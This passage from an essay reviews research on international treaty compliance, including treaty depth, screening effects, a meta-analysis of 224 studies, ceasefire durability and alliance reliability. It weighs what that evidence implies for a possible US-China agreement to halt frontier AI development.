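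Secret breaches also make compliance look higher than it was. A researcher scoring compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1985 might have counted the Soviet Union as compliant, although it had a secret biological weapons programme.

### Shallow and deep promises

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaties most of the time, and that the threat of punishment does little to explain this. Governments negotiate treaties and can refuse to sign, so the terms usually suit those who join. Ministries then write the rules into their routines, and it would take a lot of effort to keep reconsidering whether to comply. Officials also feel some obligation to keep their country's promises.

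Chayes and Chayes thought that states that fall short of their treaty obligations have usually not decided to cheat. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, or the government may lack money or trained staff, or need more time. Fines do not solve these problems. Chayes and Chayes preferred monitoring, technical help and patient discussion, and noted that states rarely write sanctions into treaties and rarely use them when they do.

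In reply, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high, but thought this was because most treaties ask for little. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty offers larger gains, but it also increases what a state can gain by cheating while its partner complies, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

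The repeated game used earlier can illustrate this. The middle column has the original payoffs, and the other two are invented:

| What one side gets each round | Shallow treaty | Original game | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It cheats, the other complies | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both cheat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount factor (d) needed for compliance | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Even a rather impatient government keeps the shallow treaty. The deep treaty is worth more to both sides but is harder to sustain. Outsiders would have to reduce a cheating government's payoff by 3 points in every later round to bring the deep treaty's patience threshold back down to 0.5.

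SALT I, the American-Soviet agreement of 1972 on offensive weapons, was shallow in this sense. It froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries then added thousands of warheads. The promise by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear launches was shallower still. A halt to frontier AI would be about as deep as a treaty can get, so Downs and colleagues would expect good compliance with shallow agreements to be very weak evidence that countries would comply with a halt.

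A weakness of their argument is that a sceptic can dismiss as shallow any treaty that states keep. Measuring depth properly requires knowing what states would have done without the treaty, which is what nobody knew to begin with.

Both sides could cite the Krasnoyarsk radar as evidence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building one deep inside Siberia. The treaty set no penalty, and the United States did not leave it. But Washington said it would not sign a new agreement on strategic weapons until the radar was gone, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it. Chayes and Chayes could point out that years of complaint and discussion brought the Soviet Union back into compliance. Downs and colleagues could answer that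 the discussion worked because the United States was withholding something Moscow wanted. The radar was also unfinished, so the Soviet Union had gained almost nothing from it.

### Whether treaties screen states or constrain them

Because countries choose whether to sign, a treaty that has no effect can still appear to work. Suppose 90% of signatories avoid some practice, compared with 50% of other countries. If the signatories had given up the practice before they joined, the entire 40-point difference may predate the treaty.

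Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday foreign transactions, a promise with little formal enforcement behind it. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these countries imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the IMF had encouraged countries to lift their restrictions before accepting, so the countries that accepted were mostly those already able and willing to comply. When she modelled the decisions to sign and to comply together, allowing for hidden factors that could influence both, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared.

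In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that her model relied on strong assumptions. They compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and concluded that the treaty both screened countries and constrained the ones that joined.

That reading seems more plausible, but matching can only use what researchers can observe, such as a country's trade or its past restrictions. Two governments may match on everything observable while one privately intends to cheat. In a treaty on AI, the other side most needs to know about that intention.

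### A review of 224 studies

In the broadest survey, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) looked at studies of treaties on every subject. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies, but only 82 reported their results in enough detail to pool in a meta-analysis. The analysis covers 53 treaties and 199 estimates of their effects.

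Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, whose members saw worse human rights practices, no better health and more child labour. Two of the largest benefits outside economics, less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, were associated with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

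Outside trade and finance, the review compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty:

| Feature | Associated with better results? |
|---|---|
| Enforcement, such as fines or expulsion | Yes |
| Complaint procedures | No |
| Oversight | No |
| Transparency | No |

Poirier and Hoffman conclude, more strongly than the evidence supports, that treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement. If they are right, most of the AI proposals described earlier are probably not worth the effort either.

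The comparison between treaties with and without enforcement is observational. States that agree to penalties may care more about the outcome, and they might have complied better anyway. The final result also covers a narrower kind of enforcement than the review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which counted "naming and shaming" as well as fines. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier describes the narrower kind as a specific consequence delivered by a court, committee or other legal authority.

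The failure of oversight and transparency does not necessarily contradict the repeated game, where inspection deters only because the injured side can respond by cheating too. Under human rights treaties, other governments will not respond to torture by torturing their own prisoners, so even a thorough report on the abuse carries no threat of retaliation in kind. Oversight under these treaties also often consists of a committee reading a government's report on itself, which is very different from inspectors counting chips.

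Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. This may be because a country that raises its tariffs can expect other countries to raise theirs and its own exporters to complain. Two powers with an AI agreement could also retaliate, since each could restart its own programme if the other cheated. But the first to cheat might win permanently, which no country can do by raising a tariff first.

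### What the security result is worth

The finding on security treaties is probably based on only a few treaties. If the 53 treaties were spread evenly over the six subjects, each subject would have about nine, and arms control would be only part of the security group. Poirier and Hoffman write that treaties in the unsuccessful fields either did not work or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did.

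The review's method makes treaties with little evidence look ineffective. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If a treaty cuts violations by 30%, but with so few cases that the standard error is 20 percentage points, its Z is 1.5, below the usual cut-off of about 2 for statistical significance. A treaty with a 4% effect and a standard error of 1 point scores 4. The second treaty scores higher because the evidence for its effect is much stronger, even though the first might be far more useful.

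Critics have also questioned the human rights data that many of these studies use. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that organisations like Amnesty International had become stricter, looking in more places and counting more acts as abuse, so a country whose prisons improved could keep the same score. After correcting for this, he found that respect for human rights had risen over time. In later work he found that countries that ratified more human rights treaties tended to respect human rights more. The Convention on the Rights of the Child is especially hard to assess because every UN member except the United States has joined it, leaving almost no non-members for comparison.

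The review included only treaties with more than two parties, which is its most important limitation as evidence about a US-China agreement. It therefore excluded SALT I and New START (the 2010 agreement on American and Russian nuclear weapons), which are much closer precedents than a convention on children's rights.

### Effects that come early

Studies found larger effects when they measured a treaty's impact from signing. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the effects were much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from the date a treaty took legal force. He thinks treaties work mainly through socialisation, in which governments come to share an expectation about how to behave while they negotiate and sign. Poirier adds that negotiations bring officials, campaigners and journalists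 together, and that the attention this creates fades later.

This gives some support to people who value the US-China dialogue on AI even though it has produced no limits. But governments tend to sign treaties when they already want to change, so some of the early effect may come from that desire rather than from the treaty. Either way, a treaty whose influence is greatest in its first year is poorly suited to an AI halt that would have to last for decades.

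Smaller groups of negotiators also did better. According to Poirier, the most successful groups had fewer than about five countries, perhaps because their members are more alike or feel more accountable to each other. Larger groups may have to weaken the text until everyone can accept it. A deal between the United States and China would not have to satisfy a large group, but two rivals can still weaken a text on their own.

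### Ceasefires between recent enemies

Former enemies resemble the parties to an AI agreement more than the members of most UN conventions do, because each has good reason to fear the other. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, asked whether the terms of a ceasefire affect how long peace lasts or only reflect how likely the two sides were to fight again. She studied international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997, which produced only a few dozen ceasefires.

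Her method, hazard analysis, estimates the risk that a peace which has survived so far will break down in the next period. It can include a peace that still holds, such as the Korean armistice of 1953, even though no one knows when it will end. She controlled for how decisive the victory was, how much the war had cost and how strong each side was, among other things. Stronger agreements made peace last longer. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by outsiders, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long it lasted.

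Small changes in the yearly risk of war add up over a decade. If war has a 4% chance of resuming each year, peace has about a 66% chance of lasting ten years. If the yearly risk is 2%, that chance rises to about 82%. These numbers are illustrative, not Fortna's estimates.

A demilitarised zone or a joint commission does not need an outside enforcer. A zone makes a surprise attack harder, and a commission can establish that a shooting was the work of one nervous patrol. Peacekeepers often do similar work by watching, reporting and calming things down, and most of those sent between two national armies could not have stopped either one. In May 1967 Egypt told the UN force in Sinai to leave. The force had no power to stay, but its departure was a clear warning, and Israel and Egypt were at war within three weeks.

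Selection could have misled Fortna in the opposite direction from the IMF case if states wrote the strongest terms where they most expected trouble, as they did with the Black Sea and the Rhineland. Suppose that in difficult cases war resumes 60% of the time without a demilitarised zone and 40% with one, while in easy cases it resumes 30% of the time without one. If states created zones in all the difficult cases and none of the easy ones, a simple comparison would find war resuming in 40% of the cases with zones and 30% of those without. The zones would look harmful even though they had prevented a third of the wars that would otherwise have resumed in the difficult cases.

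Fortna's *Peace Time*, a book on ceasefires, finds that states usually put more into agreements where peace is hardest to keep, and that strong agreements still markedly lower the risk of another war. This is better evidence than a plain correlation, because using strong agreements in the hardest cases would make them look less effective than they are.

How a war ended may still matter more than what the parties signed. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) that ceasefires were more likely to fail when outsiders had pressed both sides to stop, and that peace lasted longer when the fighting had produced consistent results. Two armies that have fought each other to exhaustion know roughly what another war would bring. The United States and China have no such experience of an AI race, so each can still believe it would win.

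### How often allies fight

Wars have tested many alliance promises. Earlier research suggested that a state's allies joined it in war only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, suspected that this figure included many cases in which the allies had not promised to fight, so they checked what each treaty required. Some treaties cover only attacks by a named enemy or in a certain region, and many do not oblige anyone to fight. In a later case, the Falklands War of 1982, Britain's NATO allies did not fight alongside it but broke no promise, because the treaty does not cover attacks in the South Atlantic.

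Counted this way, allies kept their promises 74.5% of the time. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, then updated the data, extended them to 2003 and got a much lower figure:

| Count | Period | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, earlier wars | Before 1945 | 66% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, later wars | 1945–2003 | 22% |
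| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all wars | 1816–2003 | 50% |

The updated data lowered the figure for the older period somewhat, but most of the fall comes from adding the wars after 1945. The fall may reflect which alliances were tested, rather than governments becoming less honest. An attacker who expects an ally to fight will often leave the target alone, and the alliance then never appears in the count. The Soviet Union never invaded a NATO country, for example, so the count omits what may have been NATO's greatest success. If nuclear weapons made the strongest alliances too dangerous to test, most of the wars counted after 1945 would involve weaker ones.

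Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also found large differences between kinds of promise. States honoured 78% of neutrality agreements and 74% of promises to join an attack, but only 41% of defence pacts and 37% of non-aggression pacts. A non-aggression pact is the closest of these to an AI assurance, because each side promises only to restrain itself. The 37% covers only pacts that a war put to the test. If only 10 of 100 pacts were ever tested and states broke 6 of them, the rate would be 40% among the tested pacts but 94% overall. A government worried about AI should probably pay more attention to the rate among tested pacts, since it needs the promise to hold when the other side is most tempted to break it.

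Democracies do not seem to be more reliable partners. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports that reliability depends on a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to back out, rather than on its form of government. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* starts from the puzzle that states still sign military pacts with partners known to be unreliable. If a bad reputation does so little to keep a state out of new alliances, the fear of getting one is a weak substitute for a penalty.

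### Whether defence pacts prevent attacks

In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds studied when states started militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. This is a better measure of deterrence than an alliance's record in war, because an alliance that fails in one war may have prevented several others. States were less likely to start a dispute with a country whose allies had promised to defend it. They were more likely to start one if another state had promised to help them or to stay neutral.

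A promise can be kept and still make war more likely. In August 1939 the Soviet Union promised not to join any power that fought Germany, and Germany invaded Poland nine days later.

Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged the finding on defence pacts in *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015). They compared countries before and after each gained a pact, and found little sign that the pacts protected them. Leeds and Jesse Johnson disputed their research design in a reply. The effect of a pact is hard to isolate partly because countries look for allies when they feel threatened, so a pact and a dispute may both follow from the same danger.

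Leeds studied guarantees in the strict sense, those given by an outside power, such as Britain's to Belgium. No outside power could credibly give one to the United States and China, so her finding, even if right, applies mainly to smaller states that the two might jointly police.

### From averages to one agreement

In the earlier trust dilemma, a government had to be at least two thirds sure that its rival would cooperate. The 74.5% from the first alliance count meets that threshold but the 50% from the second does not, which is a good reason not to use either number in the calculation. An average for Bulgarian, Prussian and Egyptian promises to fight is weak evidence of whether China would keep a promise not to train a model, and anything Washington learned about China's data centres should quickly outweigh it.

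The averages are more useful for judging treaty designs. Fortna's work supports measures that make surprise moves harder and clear up false alarms, even when nobody will punish a breach. The review by Hoffman and colleagues gives reason not to assume that reports and committees will do the same. A negotiator with limited influence should therefore seek access for inspectors to large data centres before asking for another annual statement of compliance.

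Like Ostrom's experiments, these studies don't involve any promise whose breach could permanently decide who wins. An average effect also counts a serious breach as one bad result among many, but in AI one successful breach might matter more than decades of compliance.

Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are more similar to an AI agreement, but there have been fewer than a dozen, too few for reliable statistics. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection, although the treaty set no penalty for a breach. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The United States tried for several years to change Russia's behaviour, then left the treaty in 2019. It had time to try because the new missile did not threaten to make its own forces useless.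 With AI, a government might have to decide within weeks whether to leave an agreement, while its rival denied any breach.
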